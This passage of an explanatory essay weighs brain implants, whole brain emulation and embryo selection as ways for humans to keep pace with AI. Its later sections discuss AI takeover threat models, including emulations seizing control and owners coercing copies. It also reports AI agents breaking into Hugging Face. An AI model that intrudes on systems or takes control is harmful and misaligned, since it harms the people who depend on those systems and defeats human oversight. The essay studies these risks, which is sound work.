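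Typing shows how the calculation works. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the information in English text at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, so the typist produces 10 to 15 bits per second. The rate is this low because English is predictable, and a reader who has seen "brai" can usually guess the next letter. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26), and the typist would produce 47 bits per second. How hard she hits the keys isn't counted because it doesn't change the text.

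*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. If the brain can turn all that input into only about 10 bits of deliberate choice per second, slow fingers are not the main limit, and a faster connection would be idle most of the time while the person decided what to do.

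Neuralink's results so far are consistent with this. Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with about 150 working electrodes, while the best published figure from later participants, most of whom had better signals, is only a little above 10. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". The prediction could still come true, but the record had barely risen by January 2026. The cursor task may be part of the reason, since users have to find each target and steer towards it however good the implant is.

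Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the estimated limit of 10 bits per second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises their comment. Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, puts the rate needed to coordinate the joints at 465 bits per second. It has a commercial reason to emphasise the higher number, but the distinction between thought and movement is sound. Deciding to pick up a cup takes far fewer bits than moving the shoulder, elbow and fingers smoothly. An implant that carried all the information for movement could make a robotic arm feel much more natural without making its user think any faster.

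Estimates of the information rate of speech also vary, depending on what the listener already knows. Researchers who compared 17 languages found that speech carries about 39 bits per second in each. But *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured only 13 in English conversation, because a listener who has followed the context can predict much of what comes next. This difference hardly affects a comparison with a trillion bits per second.

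A better argument for Musk is that all these estimates come from people using their natural bodies for fixed tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises this point, but also suggests that people may form their next intention more slowly than a device can transmit it. An architect might picture a building in a minute and need an hour to draw it. An implant that could read the picture directly would save most of that hour, even if the architect imagined no faster.

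Researchers have taken a first step in this direction by reconstructing pictures from people's brain scans, as Aleph describes. But the people were looking at the pictures, not imagining them, and the method required an MRI scanner. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims that the company's implant transfers more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed. This doesn't show that a person could choose what to say or do at that rate.

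A faster connection into the brain would have a similar problem. The retina already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, but someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in only 20 to 30 bits of text per second. The eye could take in words much faster, so the time needed to understand them is the main limit on reading speed.

Bandwidth is probably not the most important difference between people and AI. A person with a perfect connection to a computer would still reason at human speed, as Chalmers suspected of any system with a biological core. The connection would save time in expressing ideas and instructions, but the AI could still do most of its thinking without waiting for the person.

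### Restoring an ability or exceeding the normal range

An implant that works half as well as a hand or a voice greatly helps someone who can't move or speak, but an implant has to beat ordinary performance to count as enhancement. The table compares the best results with ordinary performance.

| Task | Best result with an implant | People without paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor | Just above 10 bits per second | 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse |
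| Typing | Up to 40 words a minute | 36 words a minute on a phone |
| Speaking | 78 words a minute | About 160 words a minute |

The cursor result comes closest to evidence of enhancement. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that within his first week, Nick, a Neuralink participant, controlled a cursor better than the normal range for people using a mouse. But this compares one of Neuralink's best users with average mouse users, on a task that Neuralink chose. People who play fast computer games might well beat him. The typing comparison has the same weakness, and a good typist at a full keyboard is about three times as fast as the best Neuralink result.

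Both active trials listed in Neuralink's *Patient Registry* are for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment, so neither can show whether an implant would help a healthy person with two working hands. None of the results above shows that an implant improves memory, reasoning or the ability to learn.

Sumner Norman, one of Merge's founders, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because the devices that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. That may be true of the hardware, but the benefits don't increase as smoothly. A cursor speed of 8 bits per second can transform the life of someone who otherwise can't use a computer, but a person who can use a mouse would gain almost nothing from it and would still face the risks of brain surgery.

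Progress has also been slow compared with AI. The best cursor speed rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to just over 10 by January 2026, doubling about every six years. METR's time horizon has doubled about every six and a half months even on its slowest trend. These are different quantities, and the cursor trend is weak because it rests on two results from different tasks. But anyone who expects implants to keep pace with AI needs a reason to expect much faster progress.

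AI might provide one, because decoders are AI software. Card and colleagues got their best accuracy after switching to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. But a better decoder can only recover more of what the user is trying to say or do, and the best cursor users have already matched the speed of ordinary mouse use.

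## Brain emulation

An implant leaves nearly all of a person's thinking to the biological brain, whereas brain emulation would copy a particular brain and move all of its thinking to a computer. Researchers still measure progress against the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces thought. The engineers would need a complete inventory of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom considered emulation a better-defined goal than AI, and one that seemed achievable by extrapolating current technology.

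### Scan, translate, simulate

In the roadmap's first step, scanning, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice through a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected to need slices 50 nanometres thick and images that show details as small as 5 nanometres.

Software then turns the images into a model. It lines up the slices, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It also has to identify each cell's type and estimate the strength of each synapse.

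Finally, a computer runs the model, recalculating the state of every neuron many times a second. The emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to take far less computing power than the brain.

Brain emulation works only if a model can leave out the brain's finest details and still reproduce its behavior. An engineer can emulate an old computer this way, by copying its logic without tracking the currents in its circuits. But if small-scale chemistry in the brain keeps changing what happens at larger scales, as small eddies do in a turbulent fluid, those details can't be left out and emulation may be infeasible. Nobody yet knows which is true of the brain.

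A program can also imitate a person without any of this. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. They call such a program a simulation, whereas an emulation has to produce the right answer by the same internal process as the brain.

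### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Even a perfect one doesn't determine what a brain does. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to a third neuron, which fires when its total input reaches 1. A negative number in the table means the synapse discourages firing.

| Strength of A's synapse | Strength of B's synapse | The third neuron fires when |
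|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | A and B both fire |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | either of them fires |
| 1.2 | −0.6 | A fires and B doesn't |

The wiring is the same in all three rows. Real neurons also differ in how easily they fire and how quickly they recover, which depends on proteins that electron microscopes mostly can't identify. Other chemicals spread beyond the synapses and alter many neurons at once.

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that tested 23,433 pairs of these neurons by activating one neuron in each pair with light and watching the other. Signals often took different routes from those the diagram suggested, partly because neurons released chemicals outside their synapses.

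Critics ask why anyone should expect a digital human when there is still no convincing digital worm. Schons takes this objection seriously in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he answers that scientists lack complete recordings of the worm's neurons at work. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that can crawl, because a crawling worm twists too much for software to follow. This explains the failure to emulate a worm, but recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will be much harder.

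Researchers can sometimes infer details of a brain that they can't measure. Michigan Public's *AI met fruit fly, and a better brain model emerged* (2024) reports on a virtual network based on the fly's visual system. Its builders copied the connections from the real wiring and inferred their unknown strengths by training the network to detect motion. The trained network then predicted how individual neurons behave. This worked for a circuit whose function they knew, but nobody can specify the function of a whole human brain in the same way.

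Learning is even harder to emulate, because it changes the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical analysis posted on LessWrong, points out that most brain models keep synaptic strengths fixed. A person emulated that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but couldn't form new memories. To learn how synapses change, researchers would have to watch the same ones for days, but the microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

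### From fly to mouse to human

A cubic millimetre contains a million billion cubes 10 nanometres across. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so storing it at one byte per cube takes half an exabyte (500,000 terabytes), and two bytes per cube takes one exabyte. The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' storage estimates for the mouse and human. The fly estimate is the mouse estimate scaled down by the ratio of brain volumes in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

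| Animal | Neurons | Images at 10 nanometres | Largest detailed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 100 terabytes | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 exabyte | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

Compression can shrink such images by up to 128 times, so storage alone is unlikely to prevent brain emulation. The computing power needed to emulate a human brain is far less certain because it depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give estimates that span 28 powers of ten. They also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing power, using a fast trend in supercomputers and a slower one in ordinary computers.

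| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Forecast year, fast to slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 to 2023 |
| Each neuron's firing | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 to 2068 |
| Chemicals in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 to 2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 to 2201 |

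Enough time has passed to check the first two rows. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on the brain's computing power, Carlsmith wrote that a $10,000 graphics chip could perform up to 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A million dollars therefore bought about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which is a hundredth of the fast trend's projection for 2019 but ten times the slow trend's projection for 2023.

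Carlsmith thought that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. That figure is for a machine that can use any method. Copying how the brain does those tasks could take thousands of times more computation.

### What the emulation claims rest on

The map of a female fly's brain is the field's greatest success so far. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and other scientists spent five years turning them into a diagram. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a complete map of a male fly's brain.

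The MICrONS project recorded neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Because the activity and wiring come from the same animal, modellers can test whether the wiring predicts the activity. But the map covers only a fragment of a brain and isn't an emulation.

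Several groups have gone further and run models of whole brains or large parts of them.

| Model | What researchers measured | What they assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Berkeley, 2024 | The wiring of a whole brain | Identical simple neurons, most of them silent, with no learning |
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | An MRI scan of one researcher's brain | The connections between individual neurons, and most of the synapses |
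| Mouse cortex, Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | Cell types and regional connections, pooled from databases | The detailed wiring of any particular mouse |
| Fly with a body, Eon Systems, 2026 | The existing fly wiring | The nerve cord that controls the fly's legs |

The Berkeley team sent artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. Schons reports that the result matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring explains a lot about simple reflexes. The virtual fly couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

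The Fudan model had all 86 billion neurons but only about 600 synapses for each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The researchers guessed the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show a single cell. On 14,000 graphics chips, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. It tested computers more than brain science, as did the Fugaku model, which SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes as having nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

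Eon's claim attracted the most attention. In March 2026 the company posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* says that Eon had joined the Berkeley brain model to a simulated body built by engineers in Lausanne. Philip Shiu, who led the Berkeley work and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, is a senior scientist at Eon. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* notes that Eon had published code for the existing brain model but not for the new part, its connection to the body.

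Neuroscientists objected strongly, asking how the brain model could control the legs without a model of the nerve cord, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation after reading its technical explanation. In response, *The digital sphinx* describes a deliberately absurd experiment that tested whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. After enough training, the combination moved convincingly, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

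A newer project aims for a less exact copy of the brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. If the model learns to predict the data without reproducing the circuits that produced them, it will be a simulation in Zanichelli's sense.

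### The price of a mouse and a human

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion in labor. Google has since released a tracing tool that, by Schons's account, cuts this checking about 80-fold. If that holds for a whole brain, the checking would cost about $90 million to $260 million. Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, helped by a technique that swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes.

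A map is only part of an emulation. Schons gives these estimates for the whole job, and calls the mouse and human ones optimistic.

| Emulation | Cost and date | With his margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | About $100 million, in 3 to 8 years | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion, in the 2030s | $10 billion, up to ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars, late 2040s | Hundreds of billions, 20 to 50 years later |

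The human estimate assumes that prices will keep falling. Schons calculates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices. The LessWrong analysis estimates that the imaging would cost about $4 billion if engineers combined the best existing methods, which nobody has done. That imaging would take about 16,000 microscopes running for a year.

Past forecasts also give reason for caution. Henry Markram, who set out to build a complete simulation of the human brain, suggested that digital brains might represent its inner workings by 2020. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation today, so a large increase in funding could speed up the work, but the chemistry and microscopy would still take time.

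Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. It would therefore be a generic human, without any one person's memories or character. Copying a particular person is a further step, and whether the copy would be that person is a separate question.

### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how cheap emulations might change society. He assumes that people learn to emulate brains before they build AI that can do most jobs, and that nobody understands the emulations well enough to redesign them much.

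An employer who needs another engineer can then copy a good one for the price of the hardware. Competition pushes wages down to about that price, and most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical emulation, or "em", thinks perhaps a thousand times faster than a human. Many work for only a few hours, to finish one task, and then end or retire to a slower speed. The economy doubles every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living, but those who own investments get rich. Hanson thinks this era might last only a year or two.

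He expects the ems to leave human wealth alone because they would rely on the same property laws among themselves. But two calendar years would be two thousand years for an em running a thousand times faster than a human. Few human institutions have lasted that long, and humans would be relying on these laws to protect their property after they had stopped contributing any work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment applies here even if every em is a decent person.

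Present hardware is far too expensive for this economy. The LessWrong analysis estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and run at most about five times faster than a person. Using 20,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. If it ran at human speed, its price would have to halve between seven and eight times to match the professional's. The author wrote the analysis with help from an AI model and presents the figures as rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Hanson's economy to be affordable now.

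### Would emulated people be safer than AI?

Proponents hope that an emulation would have human values from the start, because a faithful copy of a kind and sensible person should remain kind and sensible. Eon says it wants emulation "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Schons began studying emulation for a similar reason but is now less certain that it would help.

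In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted this argument. He accepted that people might understand emulations better than an artificial mind, and that the change might come more slowly. But he thought partial results could be dangerous, because researchers who discover how the cortex learns could build that method into an AI long before they can copy a whole person. The AI would then have the brain's abilities without its values. This worry is realistic, since the US intelligence research agency that funded MICrONS did so partly to find better machine learning methods.

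Bostrom's other objection is that emulations wouldn't remove the danger from AI, because somebody could still build a superintelligence later. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk of its own. Emulations would then have to reduce the later risk from AI to below about 16% to make people safer overall. A world run by clever, fast and careful emulations might well manage that, but one full of competing companies of emulations might not.

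Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg took a more favourable view, with conditions, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were slow, because the copies would change the world more gradually. Computers have become much faster since, which weakens that reason for optimism. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that safety depended heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, emulation looks comparatively safe, but if computing power is easy to steal, a thief could run thousands of copies of a stolen mind. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it would be rash to assume that owners will be able to protect their machines.

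An emulation would also be unusually easy to abuse. Its owner could pause it, copy it, or run it through the same conversation a thousand times to find out which threat works. If the owner disliked its scruples, they could try altering it and keep whichever version obeyed. Unlike a human employee, it couldn't resign or leave. This treatment would be a terrible wrong to emulations if they are conscious, and it would give whoever controlled the computers a loyal workforce of any size.

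Even a well-meaning developer could get an emulation's values wrong. The LessWrong analysis argues that small errors in its learning rules might act like long-term drug use, leaving someone recognisable but with different emotions and judgement. The analysis also expresses doubt that we should trust a human mind more than a language model that developers have studied and tested extensively. That comparison is fairly generous to language models, because nobody can reliably read their goals. But nobody has tested how a good person would behave as software with a thousand copies and the ability to rewrite herself.

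Emulation is better understood as another possible route to takeover than as an alternative to it. Chalmers counted emulations as AI in his argument for an intelligence explosion. A group of fast emulations, or the people who owned them, could take control without having alien goals. Emulations could help prevent a takeover if developers copied trustworthy people accurately, kept the copies secure, and persuaded governments to hold back other advanced AI in the meantime. Holding back other advanced AI would reduce the danger even without emulations.

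## Genetic enhancement of intelligence

Genetic enhancement would try to give some children better biological brains, without adding machinery as implants and brain emulation do. Companies already sell a weak version. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics, announced a new set of genetic models in September 2026 with the words "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too".

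### How embryo selection works

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one and read the embryo's DNA. A company then computes a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters any DNA, so the parents can only choose among combinations of variants they already carry.

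The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

```
average gain = spread of predicted scores among siblings × expected maximum of n draws
```

where *n* is the number of embryos and the spread is a standard deviation. If you draw ten numbers from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the largest will average about 1.54. The largest of five will average 1.16, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.24. A thousand embryos therefore only double the gain from ten.

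IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. If a genetic score explains a share *s* of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √*s*. Siblings differ less than strangers because they inherit their variants from the same two parents. Only half of the variance in the score lies among siblings, so the standard deviation of their predicted IQs is 15 × √(*s*/2).

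Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 points, which multiplied by 1.54 gives a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. The formula gives that spread for a score that explains 50% of the variance, far more than any score available then or now explains. With a score that explains 5%, the spread is about 2.4 points and the gain is 3.6.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) checked this reasoning in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* by simulating embryos from the genomes of real adults. Their genetic score for IQ explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, and choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. One round of IVF typically produces five viable embryos. Older women usually have fewer, because about 60% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when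 the mother is 40.

These are averages, and any one child can turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the score explains 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' IQs, captures all the genetic influence on the trait. The best of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125. The child would have about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

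### Why scores weaken within families and across ancestries

Researchers build polygenic scores by comparing large numbers of mostly unrelated people, who differ in their circumstances as well as their genes. Suppose well-educated parents tend to carry a certain variant and also fill their homes with books. Their children will tend to have both the variant and higher test scores, even if the variant has no effect on the brain. Including the variant in a polygenic score will help predict which of two strangers does better on a test, but it won't help parents choose between two embryos, because both would grow up in the same home.

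Researchers at King's College London measured this problem by comparing siblings with each other and with the wider population, using a study that followed twins from age seven to 26. Most research assumes without checking that genetic differences work the same way among siblings as in the wider population, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, according to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*. Scores for height and body mass lost less predictive power when siblings were compared with each other.

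When a genetic score is less accurate, the gain from embryo selection falls by a smaller proportion, because the gain depends on the square root of the variance the score explains. If a score explained 5% of the variance in intelligence but half of that reflected family circumstances, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 3.6 IQ points to 2.6.

*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that scores also predict best in populations like those researchers studied. Most of the variants in a score are markers that happen to lie near a variant that affects the trait. A marker can be reliably inherited with that variant in Europeans but much less often in people whose ancestors lived elsewhere. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings of European ancestry, so its results provide little evidence of how well the score would work for most of the world's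 parents.

### What the companies claim

Nucleus advertises a gain of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the score would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the gain from using it is about half as large. Freedom Bunker reports that the company's white paper gives about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

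The white paper's figures are at least consistent with each other. It reports that the score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, and with that value the formula above gives a gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues had expected a 7-point gain to require genetic data from about ten million people, but Nucleus trained its score on data from about 500,000. Better statistical methods may explain some of the difference.

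Another part comes from an adjustment for luck in test results. Nucleus tested the score against a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Results on a short test depend partly on luck, so the company adjusted its figure upwards to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, roughly what researchers have measured, the score explains only about 11% of the variance in actual test results, which gives a gain of 5.5 points. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about underlying ability. But it depends on the reliability estimate, and buyers comparing companies need to know which ones have adjusted their figures.

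The adjustment for unreliable tests also matters for judging whether Nucleus's claim is possible. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, took a ceiling of 14% from a large study of siblings and calculated that even an ideal score of this type would gain only about 6 points when choosing from ten embryos. Nucleus's 19% is above that ceiling, but Gusev's figure is not adjusted for unreliable tests. If the tests in the sibling study were as noisy as the Biobank's, the adjusted ceiling would be about 23%. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used 33% and got a ceiling of 9 points, but did not rely on comparisons between siblings.

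| Basis | Share of variance explained | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical score in 2019 | 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus's claim | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gwern's ceiling | 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's spread | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Selecting embryos with a predictor from Herasight, a competitor, would add 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author discloses a conflict of interest. Herasight has accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions.

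In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify which embryo will be the most intelligent. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the watchdog also found the company had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal. The decision doesn't cover the new models the company announced a week later.

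Still, results for height suggest that the watchdog's criticism would apply to the new models too. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with adult children, using a score that explained 24% of the variance in height. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. A score that explains 19% of the variance in intelligence should do no better at picking out the cleverest sibling, even if selecting by it raises the average by several points.

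Doctors' organisations are even more sceptical. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, even for disease. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), its ethics committee declined to discuss choosing non-medical traits, which it considers outside reproductive medicine.

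### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom predict in their abstract that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They predict much larger effects if people could also make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It could then repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. If each round added 7 IQ points, five rounds would add 35.

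The unsolved step is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have produced working eggs this way in mice, but Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that the method was not close to human use. Each round would also depend more heavily on the score. Researchers fit scores to the range found in existing people, and nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants would still add up in someone far outside that range. A small error in the score could grow with every round.

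Gene editing would change the variants directly. Gwern argues in *Embryo editing* that its main advantage is that gains can accumulate, whereas selection is limited to the best embryo available. The largest effect found in one 2015 study was about half an IQ point per copy of a variant. At that rate, 30 successful edits would add 15 points, though most variants have smaller effects and the largest estimates in such studies tend to be too high.

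To raise intelligence by editing embryos, scientists would first have to work out which genetic variants affect the brain and which are only inherited alongside those that do. Then they would have to make dozens or hundreds of changes in one embryo without damaging the rest of its DNA, and nobody has shown how to do that safely. If each edit independently had a 99% chance of causing no harm, 50 edits would all go well about 60% of the time, and 500 edits less than 1% of the time.

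Even a perfect method of genetic enhancement would take more than two decades to produce a researcher, because a child conceived in 2027 would be about 22 in 2050, old enough to start a research career. Enhancing adults would avoid this delay, but the available methods do very little. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate give healthy people small, temporary improvements on some tests, and studies of electrical stimulation through the scalp have had inconsistent results.

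### Smarter people as a route to alignment

Some of the people most worried about AI takeover favour enhancement. Shulman co-wrote the embryo selection paper while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Yudkowsky and Soares, who work there, hope that people with augmented intelligence could solve the alignment problem during the halt they call for.

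Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for enhancement on the claim that humanity may not get a second chance after its first serious failure with a superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from things that break, but nobody could repair a superintelligence that had already taken control. Researchers would need to know beforehand whether their plan would work, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people today are far too easily convinced by plans that wouldn't. They hope that much more intelligent people would recognise a bad plan and keep looking for a better one.

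Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that enhancement might still help, because controlling a superintelligence requires more foresight than making AI more capable, which people can do by trial and error. Extra intelligence might therefore speed up safety work more. His argument is weaker if alignment also depends on experiments. It is strongest alongside a halt to AI development, which would stop enhanced researchers from using their abilities to build superintelligence instead of working out how to make it safe.

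A small average gain could noticeably increase the number of exceptional people. In a group of 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 135 would score above 145. If the average rose by 3 points and the spread stayed the same, about 260 would. With Nucleus's 7 points, about 570 would. But these people would be about as able as the best researchers already alive, and Yudkowsky and Soares's hope seems to require people who are considerably better, which would take repeated selection or editing.

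McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, thinks that cognitive enhancement could reduce the danger from AI. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. On these assumptions, a 25-year halt alone would halve the risk to 25% before any enhanced child had started work. Enhanced researchers who worked twice as fast could then remove the rest in about 12 years instead of 25.

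Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject the assumption of linear progress, since they doubt that present researchers are making that kind of progress. McAleese notes that alignment research becomes more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right techniques. They would lack that advantage during a halt. On his figures, the delay would be worthwhile only if it added less than about one percentage point a year to other existential risks, such as those from engineered diseases.

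### Objections to enhancement

A plan that relies on enhanced children needs every country able to build advanced AI to halt its development for at least two decades, because otherwise the children will grow up too late to help. If governments could enforce such a halt, that alone would remove the immediate danger, and enhancement would be one way to use the time.

The children would bear the medical risks of embryo selection. Karavani and colleagues point out that the variants that raise predicted IQ also tend to raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Dairy cattle and chickens bred for production ended up with serious health problems. In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score, so no child selected this way has grown up yet. Parents who pick an embryo for its score may also pass over one that looks healthier under a microscope.

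Enhancement would also cost more than most families can afford. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, one woman said she had spent about $10,000 on Nucleus's screening, and patients must also pay for IVF. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns of a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots. A government could pay for everyone, but it would then be deciding which children people should have.

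Genetic selection for intelligence has a terrible history. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, wanted to breed people for higher intelligence, and several countries later sterilised people by force because officials considered their minds defective. Supporters of embryo selection reply that they offer parents a choice and force nobody. *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, a Truthout article by a geneticist, argues that the practice still needs a biological standard for a good life, which devalues disabled people. The argument from choice is also weaker for a programme meant to produce alignment researchers, because the programme would have its own purpose for the children.

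A polygenic score for reasoning tests does not predict whether someone will be careful, honest or willing to admit a mistake. Many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are extremely intelligent, and some of them say publicly that it could kill everyone. Enhanced children would disagree about the danger too, and some of the most gifted might join the race.

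## Whether merging with machines would prevent a takeover

Some people who build advanced AI hope that humans can avoid losing to machines by joining them. Altman's *The Merge* (2017) argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate and only one can. Altman would therefore prefer a single team whose members all care about one another, and he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Without a merger, he guessed, humans will start up digital intelligence, much as a small program starts up a computer, and then fade away.

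Elon Musk similarly fears that AI will make people obsolete unless they greatly augment themselves by merging with it, according to Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*. They find his account of how this would happen much less clear. Ray Kurzweil expects people to start with brain-computer interfaces, then put microscopic robots inside the brain, and finally move their minds to computers. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that without such a fusion people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world.

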